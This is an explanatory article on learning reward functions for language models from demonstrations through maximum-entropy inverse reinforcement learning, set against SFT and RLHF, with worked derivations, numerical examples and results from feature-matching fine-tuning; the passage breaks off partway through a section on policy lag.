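# Learning a reward for language models from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning

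## Language models, rewards and the two kinds of human data

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of documents. Developers then tune it to answer requests well, using two kinds of human data. A demonstration is a prompt with one high-quality response. A preference label is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers usually train the model to imitate the demonstrations directly and use the preference labels to fit a reward, a function that scores responses and guides further training. The methods covered here learn the reward from demonstrations instead, without preference labels. They are based on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

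### A language model as a policy

Language models handle text as tokens, which can be whole words or fragments such as "-ing". Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the start of the response. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws the token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write it in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

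π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of just 100 tokens. Nobody can evaluate a sum over all possible responses, such as the one that appears below.

π is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) apply these terms to language models in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the effect of the action is that the token joins the text. This effect is known in advance, whereas a robot has to discover what its movements do to the world. The set-up lacks a reward, however. No rule computes how good a summary or a piece of advice is, as the rules of Go determine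 who wins, so developers have to get the reward from data. For most purposes it is enough to treat the whole response as a single action with reward r(x,y).

Zeng and colleagues illustrate both kinds of data with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration consists of that prompt and one good response, which advises the student to acknowledge the delay, give a reasonable explanation, and send something like the short apology it provides, with a blank for the new deadline. The preference pair contains this polite response and a second one, which advises the student to plead lack of time and leave the professor to put up with it. A label marks the polite response as better.

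A demonstration is evidence that a response is good, but it does not include a worse response for comparison. A preference label identifies a rejected response, but the preferred one may still be poor, since a labeller picks one even when both are bad. Labellers often face two poor responses because, in the usual pipeline, both come from the model being trained.

### Imitation: supervised fine-tuning

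The expert is whoever or whatever wrote the demonstrations, typically a person but sometimes a stronger language model. Calling it the expert doesn't mean its responses are good. We write p_E(y|x) for the probability that the expert answers prompt x with response y. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the policy to maximise the average of log π(y|x) over the demonstrations. Because the logarithm turns the product above into a sum, this is the same as training the policy to predict each token of the expert's response from the tokens before it. Pre-training does the same with different text.

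There is a second way to describe what SFT does, and much of the later argument depends on it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. For the expert and the policy, KL(p_E || π) equals the average of log p_E(y|x) minus the average of log π(y|x), with both averages taken over the expert's responses. Training cannot change the first average, so maximising the second, which is the SFT objective, minimises the divergence.

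The order of the two distributions can change which policy counts as closer to the expert. Suppose the expert gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time. One policy always gives A. Another gives A, B and a bad answer C a third of the time each. KL(p_E || π) is infinite for the first policy, because it assigns no probability to B, and log 1.5, about 0.41, for the second. KL(π || p_E) is log 2, about 0.69, for the first policy and infinite for the second, because the expert never gives C. SFT uses the first order, so it penalises a policy heavily for missing anything the expert does and only mildly for spreading some probability over things the expert does not do.

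SFT is known in reinforcement learning by an older name, behaviour cloning, and it has a known weakness. During training every partial response comes from the expert, but in use it comes from the policy, so an early mistake can lead to text that no demonstration covers. Sun and van der Schaar cite a classic result in which the bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to language models.

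### Comparison: reinforcement learning from human feedback

After SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to preference labels and then trains the policy on that reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave this pipeline its standard form, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank the model's outputs. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model used 33,000, and the final reinforcement learning used 31,000 with no human labels.

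To get from "this one is better" to a number, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. One can derive the formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each reward with a random error from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, and picks whichever response looks better. Fitting r means choosing it to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which raises the reward of the preferred response relative to the other.

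The assumption implies that preferences are transitive, but Zeng and colleagues show that pooling labels from several people can easily violate this, even when each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses in the order 3, 1, 2, another in the order 2, 3, 1 and a third in the order 1, 2, 3. In their pooled labels, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each two times in three, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle.

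With a reward in hand, the second step looks for the policy that maximises

E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy itself generates. The second penalizes the policy for departing from a reference model π_ref, usually the model produced by SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy is now the first argument of the divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Because responses consist of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate the objective through them. They use a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and makes the better-scoring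 ones more probable.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to the supervised baseline in about 73%. The second figure is more relevant here, but it cannot separate the value of having a reward from the value of having more human data. The RLHF model had both a reward and human comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and the supervised model never received those comparisons.

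### The policy that a reward implies

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work on reinforcement learning:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because it is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses y.

The exponential form comes from balancing reward against a penalty for departing from the reference. Raising the probability of a response gains its reward but incurs a penalty of β log(π/π_ref). At the optimum, reward minus penalty must be the same for every response to a given prompt, since otherwise shifting probability toward responses where it is higher would improve the objective. So log(π/π_ref) equals r/β plus a constant for each prompt, which makes π/π_ref proportional to exp(r/β). The same result follows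 from writing the objective for one prompt as β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π_r). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π = π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy.

Suppose that in the example of the professor's email there are only two possible responses. The reference model gives the rude one 80% of the time and the polite one 20%, and the polite one earns 2 points more reward. With β = 1, the probability of the polite response rises from 20% to about 65%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 93%, and with β = 5 only to 27%. The reward reweights the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability however high its reward.

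Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies exp(r/β) by a common factor that Z(x) cancels. Bradley–Terry probabilities do not change either, since they depend only on differences in reward. Therefore, neither the labels nor the resulting behaviour can determine the absolute level of a reward for a given prompt.

### From behaviour back to reward

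Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the direction of the methods described so far, which go from a reward to a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

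They also identified the difficulty that has shaped the field since, which they called degeneracy. A large set of rewards fits the same behaviour. The simplest example is a constant reward. If every response gets the same score, whether 7 or 0, then no response is better than any other and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any demonstrations but useless for training.

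Less trivial rewards can also explain the expert's behaviour. An expert who always sends the professor the polite reply is optimal under any reward that ranks that reply highest, regardless of the margin or whether the rude reply ranks above or below gibberish. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Russell pointed out in 1998 and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch repeat in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

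Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies, which rules out a constant reward. Work on language models mostly uses maximum-entropy IRL instead, which assumes that the probability of a behaviour rises exponentially with its reward, rather than that the expert always picks the best. Under a constant reward, the formula for π_r predicts that the expert behaves exactly like π_ref, so demonstrations that differ from the reference model's output are evidence against a constant reward. Some ambiguity remains, including the constant that can be added to the reward for each prompt.

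### Why preference labels?

Demonstrations can in principle yield a reward, but developers have mostly learned rewards from preference labels. The usual explanation is that these labels are easier and less expensive to collect. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar add that people tend to be better at choosing between two responses than at writing one, and that asking users for ideal responses at scale would be prohibitively expensive. A reward fitted to comparisons can also help the policy outperform the people who wrote the demonstrations, since labellers can recognise a better response than they could write themselves.

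These are good reasons to collect preference labels, but weaker reasons to use demonstrations only for imitation, since the standard pipeline pays for demonstrations anyway, as OpenAI did with its 13,000 prompts. Preference labels also have problems. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), which proposes alignment from demonstrations as an alternative, points out that the same model generates both responses in a pair, so the labels can be highly uncertain and noisy, and that turning them into a reward often requires an assumption such as Bradley–Terry. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that demonstrations are more useful than conventional wisdom suggests.

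In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues ask why developers learn the reward from preference labels and not from demonstrations, even though both record choices, and a choice is evidence about the reward behind it.

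## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from routes to sentences

A choice is evidence about a reward only if some rule connects rewards to choices. For preference labels, that rule is the Bradley–Terry model. The usual rule for demonstrations comes from research on taxi routes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict a driver's route by inferring what drivers care about. The recorded routes, like demonstrations for a language model, came without the rejected alternatives.

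### Matching the expert's averages

Ziebart and colleagues describe each route ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as its miles of interstate, its miles of local road and its number of left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of these features:

r(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) = θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + …

The weights θ are unknown, but Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a learner can match the expert's performance without knowing them. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so if the learner's routes have the same average features as the expert's, they earn the same average reward whatever the weights are.

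But many different behaviours have the same averages. Suppose there are three routes to the airport, with no turns, one turn and two turns, and a driver averages half a turn per trip. A model that uses the no-turn and one-turn routes equally often matches this average. So does a model that takes the no-turn route three quarters of the time and the two-turn route one quarter. Each model excludes a route, although the driver's average gives no reason to exclude either one.

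Ziebart and colleagues settle the matter with the principle of maximum entropy, which they take from Jaynes (1957). Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

Entropy is zero when one route is certain and highest when all routes are equally probable. Among the distributions that match the expert's averages, the maximum-entropy principle selects the one with the greatest entropy, because that distribution adds no preference that the averages do not require. In the airport example, the three routes get probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. The entropy is 0.90, compared with 0.69 and 0.56 for the two models above. Each extra turn multiplies a route's probability by the same factor, about 0.43.

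### Why probability is exponential in reward

That constant factor appears in every problem of this kind. To see why, maximise the entropy under two sorts of constraint: the probabilities must add up to one, and the average of each feature must equal the expert's average, f̃. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a multiplier to each constraint and looks for the point where the combined expression is flat:

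L = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ))

The partition function Z(θ) replaces λ in making the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers θ are the weights of a reward, and the probability of a route is proportional to exp(r(ζ)). Routes with equal rewards are equally probable, and one more unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as probable.

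Substituting the solution back into L leaves log Z(θ) − θ · f̃, and the right multipliers θ are the ones that minimise it. The model gives a route ζ the log-probability θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ), so the average over the expert's demonstrations is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), which is the same expression with the sign reversed. The multipliers that enforce the constraints therefore also define the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, so finding them is maximum-likelihood estimation. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's average features minus the model's, so it is zero when the two are equal.

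In the airport example, θ = −0.83, so each turn lowers the driver's reward by 0.83. If the driver never turned, no finite θ would fit best, because making θ more negative would always make the demonstrations more probable. In general, perfectly consistent behaviour makes the inferred reward grow in magnitude without bound unless something else limits it.

### The test on taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in and around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. Their map contained over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route with 22 features based on road type, speed, lanes and turns. They fitted the feature weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations.

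The model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 75.3% for the route predicted by an earlier margin method. The margin method looks for a reward under which the observed route scores clearly higher than every alternative. Such a reward may not exist if drivers are inconsistent or care about something the features omit.

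A closer competitor, with 77.7%, was a model that chooses one road at a time. At each junction, the probability of taking a road rises exponentially with the reward of the best route beyond it. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them share their first road. The junction model splits the probability evenly at the start, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model compares whole routes and gives each a third. The two models' best guesses were about equally good, but the maximum-entropy model gave the real routes a higher average log-probability, −6.85 against −7.91. Its main advantage was in modeling the distribution of drivers' routes, and a language model also has to learn a distribution from varied demonstrations.

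### From routes to responses

For a language model, the response y takes the place of the route, and the prompt x takes the place of the origin and destination. Zeng and colleagues present the result as a discrete choice model, a type that researchers first applied to perception experiments and urban travel. In this model, the writer of a demonstration chooses one response from all possible responses.

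The same model applies to preference labels, except that the person chooses from a smaller set of responses. The choice formula reduces to Bradley–Terry if there are only two responses, the reference model assigns them equal probability, and β is 1. For a demonstration, the rejected responses are everything else the person could have written, and they enter the calculation only through the partition function.

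Entropy alone would be a poor guide here. Without any constraints, the distribution with the greatest entropy makes all strings of tokens equally probable, and almost all of them are gibberish. Matching a few average features would not change this much. Ziebart and colleagues had a milder version of the problem, since a route can go round in circles, and they limited their model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes. A pretrained language model can provide a softer limit. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so the natural step is to replace the uniform distribution with π_ref. Among the policies that match the expert's average features, we then want the one with the smallest KL(π || π_ref). In the derivation, log P becomes log(π/π_ref), and the solution becomes

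π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(θ · f(x,y)) / Z(x)

With r(x,y) = β θ · f(x,y), this is the policy π_r that is the target of RLHF. RLHF starts from a known reward, while maximum-entropy IRL starts from demonstrations and finds the policy that departs least from π_ref while agreeing with them. In IRL, β only sets the unit of reward. Doubling both r and β leaves the policy unchanged, so demonstrations cannot determine the two separately.

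Ziebart and colleagues chose their features by hand, as most early IRL researchers did. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, and reward models for text do the same. The likelihood keeps its form, with r(x,y) in place of θ · f. With a weighted sum, the likelihood has no false peaks, so following its slope upwards leads to the best weights. This is no longer guaranteed when the reward is a neural network.

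Chance complicates the theory more for robots than for text. A robot that steers left may slip to the right. A model that makes whole paths exponentially more probable the better they turn out treats a lucky slip partly as a choice. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this problem in 2008 by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. In 2010 Ziebart and others proposed causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in each action, given everything that has happened so far, and excludes the randomness of outcomes.

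Text generation needs no such correction, because in Sun and van der Schaar's set-up, choosing a token has only one possible outcome. The possible texts form a tree in which each branch is a token and each path from the root is a response. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, each given the text before it, and this sum is the causal entropy. The KL divergence from π_ref is a sum over tokens in the same way. Both versions of the theory therefore give the same distribution over responses, as long as the policy writes every token itself. If a search result or a user's reply came in the middle of the text, choosing a token could again have more than one outcome.

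One disadvantage of the tree is that it makes the partition function harder to compute. Different routes can reach the same road segment, and from there they have the same possible continuations. Ziebart and colleagues could therefore work backwards from the destination and compute one number per segment, instead of listing every route. Two different beginnings of a text never merge into the same state, so this shortcut doesn't work and developers have to estimate the partition function, or its effect on training, from samples.

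### The reward of a single token

The reward r(x,y) belongs to a complete response, but π_r divides it among the tokens. Let s be a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far. Its soft value is

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(rest|s) exp(r(x,y)/β)

where the sum covers every way of finishing the response. Before the first token, V equals β log Z(x). After the last one nothing remains to be written, so V equals r(x,y).

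Under π_r, the total probability of all responses that begin with s is π_ref(s|x) exp(V(s)/β) / Z(x), where π_ref(s|x) is the probability that the reference model's response begins with the same tokens. To get the probability of the next token, divide this quantity for the longer prefix by the same quantity for the shorter one. Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms gives

β log [π_r(token|s) / π_ref(token|s)] = V(s + token) − V(s)

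In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the situation beforehand. The right-hand side is a soft advantage, because V takes account of all continuations and not only the best one. When we add up the advantages of all the tokens in a response, the intermediate values cancel:

Σ β log [π_r(token|s) / π_ref(token|s)] = r(x,y) − β log Z(x)

In the example of the email to the professor, the reference model might start its reply with "I" half the time and "Just" half the time. After "I", it continues with "apologize" 40% of the time and "forgot" 60% of the time. After "Just", the reply is always rude. The apology has a reward of 2, the other replies have a reward of 0, and β is 1. The soft value is then 0.82 at the start, 1.27 after "I" and 2 after "apologize". The advantage is therefore 0.45 for "I" and 0.73 for "apologize". These add up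 to 1.18, which is the reward of 2 minus the starting value of 0.82. The probability of the apology rises from 20% to 65%. The word "I" isn't polite in itself, and it becomes more likely only because it can lead to the apology.

A language model generates a response one token at a time, much as the junction model chooses a route one road at a time. The junction model was wrong because it scored each road by the best route beyond it. Soft values account for every continuation, so multiplying the token probabilities gives the correct distribution over whole responses. Inverse soft Q-learning relies on this relation to learn token-level values from demonstrations.

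### Feature matching on current language models

Language model research has recently returned to matching average features directly. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun et al., 2026) proposes energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which trains a policy until its samples have the same average features as the expert's text. The features are activations from a frozen copy of the starting model, taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network.

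For each context, the loss is the squared distance between two averages, one over the policy's samples and one over expert continuations. The data contain only one expert continuation per context, so the expert average is unknown. Substituting that single continuation for the average raises the loss, on average, by an amount that does not depend on the policy, so the average direction of training stays the same.

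In each step the policy writes n continuations of the same context, with n = 4 in the experiments. If φ(y) stands for the features of a text and y_E is the expert's continuation, sample j receives the reward

r_j = 2 φ(y_j) · φ(y_E) − [2/(n − 1)] Σ φ(y_j) · φ(y_i), summed over the other samples i

The first term rewards resemblance to the expert. The second penalises resemblance to the policy's other samples, so the policy is less likely to repeat one safe continuation. A reinforcement learning step then updates the policy using these rewards. The continuations are only eight tokens long for code and four for translation, but they start from many points in each training text. Jelassi and colleagues also rescale the features so that a few strongly correlated ones do not dominate, and in some runs they add the ordinary SFT loss with a small weight.

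EBFT is provably linked to maximum-entropy theory. If the loss includes a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, the best policy is the reference model multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features. These weights maximize likelihood subject to a limit on their size. The experiments omit the penalty, so they still match average features but lose the theory's rule for choosing among policies with equal averages. EBFT also does not produce a reusable reward, because each context has its own weights and the method never computes them.

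Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions and, separately, on 40,000 samples of raw Python code. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 pairs of translated sentences. They compared EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward. For programming questions, the reward depended on whether the code passed its unit tests, and for translation it was BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The raw code had no tests, so they could not use a verifiable reward there. The table gives the average share of benchmark problems solved for code, and the average score on COMET, a quality measure where higher is better, for translation. All figures are for output generated without random sampling.

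| Training | Coding, from questions and solutions | Coding, from raw code | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 47.3% | 0.644 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 50.4% | 0.717 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 54.8% | 0.725 |
| SFT, then EBFT | 53.4% | 53.6% | 0.734 |
| Verifiable reward | 53.5% | – | 0.697 |
| SFT, then verifiable reward | 52.4% | – | 0.724 |

EBFT did about as well on code as training against unit tests, even though it used only the example solutions. The flat result for SFT in the first column combines a gain and a loss. SFT raised the score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 34.8% to 45.7%, but lowered the score on problems in eight other programming languages from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised the latter to 52.4%. The gain on HumanEval also persisted in larger models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from about 55% to 69%.

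More surprisingly, EBFT achieved a lower value than SFT on the loss that SFT itself minimises, with 0.207 against 0.289 on held-out programming questions. Jelassi and colleagues explain this by showing that their rescaled loss approximates the SFT loss for whole continuations when the policy is already close to the expert. SFT might also have done better with more tuning, since the table shows each method's best results and the search covered nine settings of EBFT's main weights but only four configurations of SFT.

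EBFT was also much slower than SFT. One pass over the programming questions took half an hour with SFT on a single H100 processor and about 36 hours with the unoptimised EBFT code. The comparison holds the data roughly equal but not the computation, which may be appropriate for a developer with few demonstrations and plenty of processors. When Jelassi and colleagues used a feature network with random weights, results became only modestly worse, and a larger pretrained network brought no improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on the policy's own samples and comparing them with expert text, rather than from the particular features used.

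### Do writers behave like noisy experts?

Interpreting r(x,y) as what the writer values requires a theory of why people write what they do, although EBFT can work without one. On the maximum-entropy account, a writer produces a response with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Bad responses are possible but become exponentially rarer as they get worse, and two equally good responses have the same relative frequency as under π_ref.

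Zeng and colleagues note that the model assumes complete knowledge of the available choices. This assumption is doubtful. A taxi driver with years of experience may know most sensible routes across Pittsburgh, but no writer considers every possible answer to a question. A writer who has never heard of a newer drug will leave it out of a medical answer. The model treats that omission as a choice, and therefore as evidence that mentioning the drug is worth less.

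The starting point is also artificial, because human writers do not begin with a language model's habits and adjust them for quality. If the demonstrations use British spelling and π_ref prefers American spelling, the best-fitting reward is higher for responses that use "colour". It also picks up differences in length, punctuation and favourite phrases, whether or not the writer cares about them. Preference labels are less affected, because both responses usually come from the same model and share its habits.

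In the model, writers' errors are independent, so they average out over more demonstrations. A widespread misconception does not average out, because many writers repeat it and the model assigns higher reward to more frequent answers. A single β also implies that writers are equally reliable on every prompt. Their answers to a hard question may vary because they are guessing, but the model gives those answers similar rewards, as if the writers found them almost equally good.

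Demonstrations alone cannot always expose these failures. If the reward can be any function, setting r(x,y) = β log [p_E(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] reproduces any expert exactly, careful or careless, provided that π_ref gives some probability to everything the expert writes. The taxi model's predictions could have been wrong, because the same 22 weights had to predict thousands of trips that were not used to fit them. A comparable test of a reward for text requires it to score responses to prompts that had no demonstrations in its training data.

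## The gradient: up on demonstrations, down on the model's own samples

The formula for the reward that reproduces the expert exactly contains p_E, which is unknown. Developers have only a dataset of demonstrations, often with a single response per prompt, so they can't compute this reward directly. Instead, they start from an initial reward model and change its parameters step by step to make the demonstrations more probable under π_r, the policy that is optimal for the current reward. Each step follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, raising the reward of demonstrations and lowering the reward of responses that π_r generates.

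### Where the second term comes from

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π_r gives

log π_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Let ∇ stand for the derivatives with respect to the reward model's parameters. The reference model does not depend on these parameters, so the first term drops out. The second term contributes ∇r(x,y)/β. The third contains a sum over all responses, and its derivative is

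∇ log Z(x) = (1/Z(x)) Σ π_ref(y′|x) exp(r(x,y′)/β) ∇r(x,y′)/β = (1/β) Σ π_r(y′|x) ∇r(x,y′)

The second equality uses the formula for π_r again. The derivative of log Z is therefore an average of ∇r over responses drawn from π_r, divided by β. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the full gradient:

∇L = (1/β) { E[∇r(x,y)] for y from p_E − E[∇r(x,y′)] for y′ from π_r }

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this gradient for language models. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses it for models that write out their reasoning before answering, with a reward that scores only the answer. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r is the list of features, and the gradient is the expert's average features minus the model's, as in the taxi study.

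The subtraction is necessary because only differences in reward affect the policy. With the first term alone, training could raise the reward of every response by the same amount, which would leave the policy unchanged. In the full gradient, such a change adds equally to both averages and cancels.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives each a third of the time, while the expert gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Let β be 1, and let the reward model have one adjustable number per response, starting at 0. The gradient for each response is then its share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the current policy.

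| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demonstrations | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Policy at the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Gradient at the start | +0.367 | −0.133 | −0.233 |
| Policy after a step of size 1 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| Final reward, log(p_E/π_ref) | 0.742 | −0.511 | −1.204 |

The first step lowers B's reward, although B appears in a fifth of the demonstrations. The policy produces B a third of the time, more often than the expert does, and the only way to make B rarer is to lower its reward relative to the other responses. A response that appears in the demonstrations can still lose reward if the policy produces it too often.

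The correction can also change direction. After five steps of size 1, the probability of B is 19.9%, slightly less than the expert's 20%, and B's reward has fallen to −0.286. Later steps raise the reward to −0.187.

The gradient is zero when the policy's probabilities equal the expert's. Setting π_r = p_E in the formula for π_r and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [p_E(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

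where c(x) is the constant for each prompt that demonstrations cannot determine. In the example, the three gradients always add up to zero, so the rewards do too. Training therefore ends at 1.066, −0.187 and −0.880, which are the values in the last row of the table plus 0.324.

The final reward depends as much on the reference model as on the expert. If the reference model had given A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the same demonstrations would lead to rewards of −0.251 for A, 1.386 for B and 0.693 for C. A would have the lowest reward despite being the expert's most frequent response. If the reference model had already matched the expert, all three rewards would have stayed at 0. The reward measures how the reference model has to change to match the expert, rather than quality on an absolute scale.

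SFT would also ideally produce a policy that matches the expert exactly, so the fixed point alone is no reason to prefer IRL. But the two methods train the policy differently, since SFT never generates a response during training.

### Samples in place of the sum

We cannot compute Z(x) outside such small examples, but we don't need its value for the gradient. Its contribution to the gradient is an average of ∇r over responses from π_r, which we can estimate by sampling. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of samples and how much ∇r varies among them, not on the number of possible responses.

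Even one sample per demonstration gives the right gradient on average. Suppose a program draws one demonstration from the example and samples one response from the starting policy. If the demonstration is B and the response is A, a step of size 1 raises the reward of B by 1 and lowers that of A by 1. If both are B, the two changes cancel. B is the demonstration 20% of the time and the policy's response 33.3% of the time, so its reward changes by −0.133 on average, as in the table.

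Single steps are noisy even at the fixed point. When the policy matches the expert, the demonstration and the policy's sample still differ 46% of the time, and each such step moves two rewards away from their correct values. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce this effect.

Researchers had long used the same procedure to train energy-based models. Such a model gives each object an energy E and a probability proportional to exp(−E), so objects with lower energy are more likely. Maximum-likelihood training lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's own samples. The policy π_r is an energy-based model with E = −r/β − log π_ref. Finn, Christiano and others connected energy-based models with IRL in 2016.

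The two fields share a practical difficulty, which is that an energy function can score an object but does not provide a way to generate one. For images, researchers often start from noise and alter it over many small steps until it resembles a sample from the model. A language model can write a response directly, but the response comes from the current policy, which equals π_r only after full training on the current reward.

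### A game between reward and policy

This is a nested problem because the reward affects the likelihood only through π_r, the policy that is optimal for it, so every change in the reward also changes the policy. Li and colleagues note that solving such problems typically requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for a language model. They avoid computing them by rewriting the problem as a game.

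The policy π_r maximises the RLHF objective, and the maximum for one prompt is β log Z(x):

β log Z(x) = max over π of { E_π[r(x,y′)] − β KL(π || π_ref) }

The log-likelihood, multiplied by β, is the expert's average reward minus β log Z(x), plus a term in log π_ref that the reward cannot affect. Substituting the expression for β log Z(x) puts a minus sign in front of the maximum, which turns it into a minimum:

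max over r, min over π: E[r(x,y)] for y from p_E − E[r(x,y′)] for y′ from π + β KL(π || π_ref)

For a fixed reward, minimising over π is the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. For a fixed policy, maximising over r widens the gap between the average reward of the demonstrations and that of the policy's own samples. The policy then moves towards responses with higher reward, which narrows the gap.

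In the three-response example, the objective starts at 0, when the reward is zero and the policy is optimal for it. The objective rises to 0.171 after the first step and reaches 0.297 at the end. By then the policy matches the expert, so the reward gap is zero and only the penalty remains. The final value is therefore β KL(p_E || π_ref), which is β times the divergence of the expert from the reference model.

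The game also shows why second derivatives are unnecessary. When the policy is optimal for the current reward, small changes in the policy have no first-order effect on the objective, including those caused by a small change in the reward. A developer can therefore hold the samples fixed and differentiate only the two reward terms. This gives the same gradient as before, up to the factor 1/β.

### The alternating algorithm

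The game leads directly to a training procedure. In the version by Li and colleagues, each round works as follows:

1. Take K prompts with their demonstrations, and let the current policy write one response to each.
2. For each prompt, change the reward model's parameters in the direction (1/β) (∇r(x,y) − ∇r(x,y′)), where y is the demonstration and y′ the policy's response.
3. Train the policy on the new reward by reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty for departing from π_ref.

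The procedure runs for T rounds. It needs no preference labels, but it does need memory for two models. Li and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computing time as two SFT runs plus generating a response to every training prompt, roughly the same as RLHF.

K determines how current the samples are. With K = 1, the policy generates a new response after every update to the reward. Because generation is slow, Li and colleagues use a large K and few rounds. To train a separate reward model, they use one round, so all the policy's samples come from the initial model, and the policy starts learning only after the reward is finished. Cai and colleagues update the reward and the policy once per batch.

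### When the policy lags behind the reward

The gradient is exact only if the samples come from π_r. In practice the sampling policy lags behind π_r, either because reinforcement learning has not finished or because the samples date from an earlier round.

Suppose we update the reward in the three-response example ten times with step size 1, using samples from the starting policy each time. The gradient stays at +0.367, −0.133 and −0.233 because neither the demonstrations nor the samples change. After three steps the rewards are about right, and a policy trained on them would give A 72% of the time. But the updates continue at the same size, and after ten steps the optimal policy would give A 99.1% of the time.

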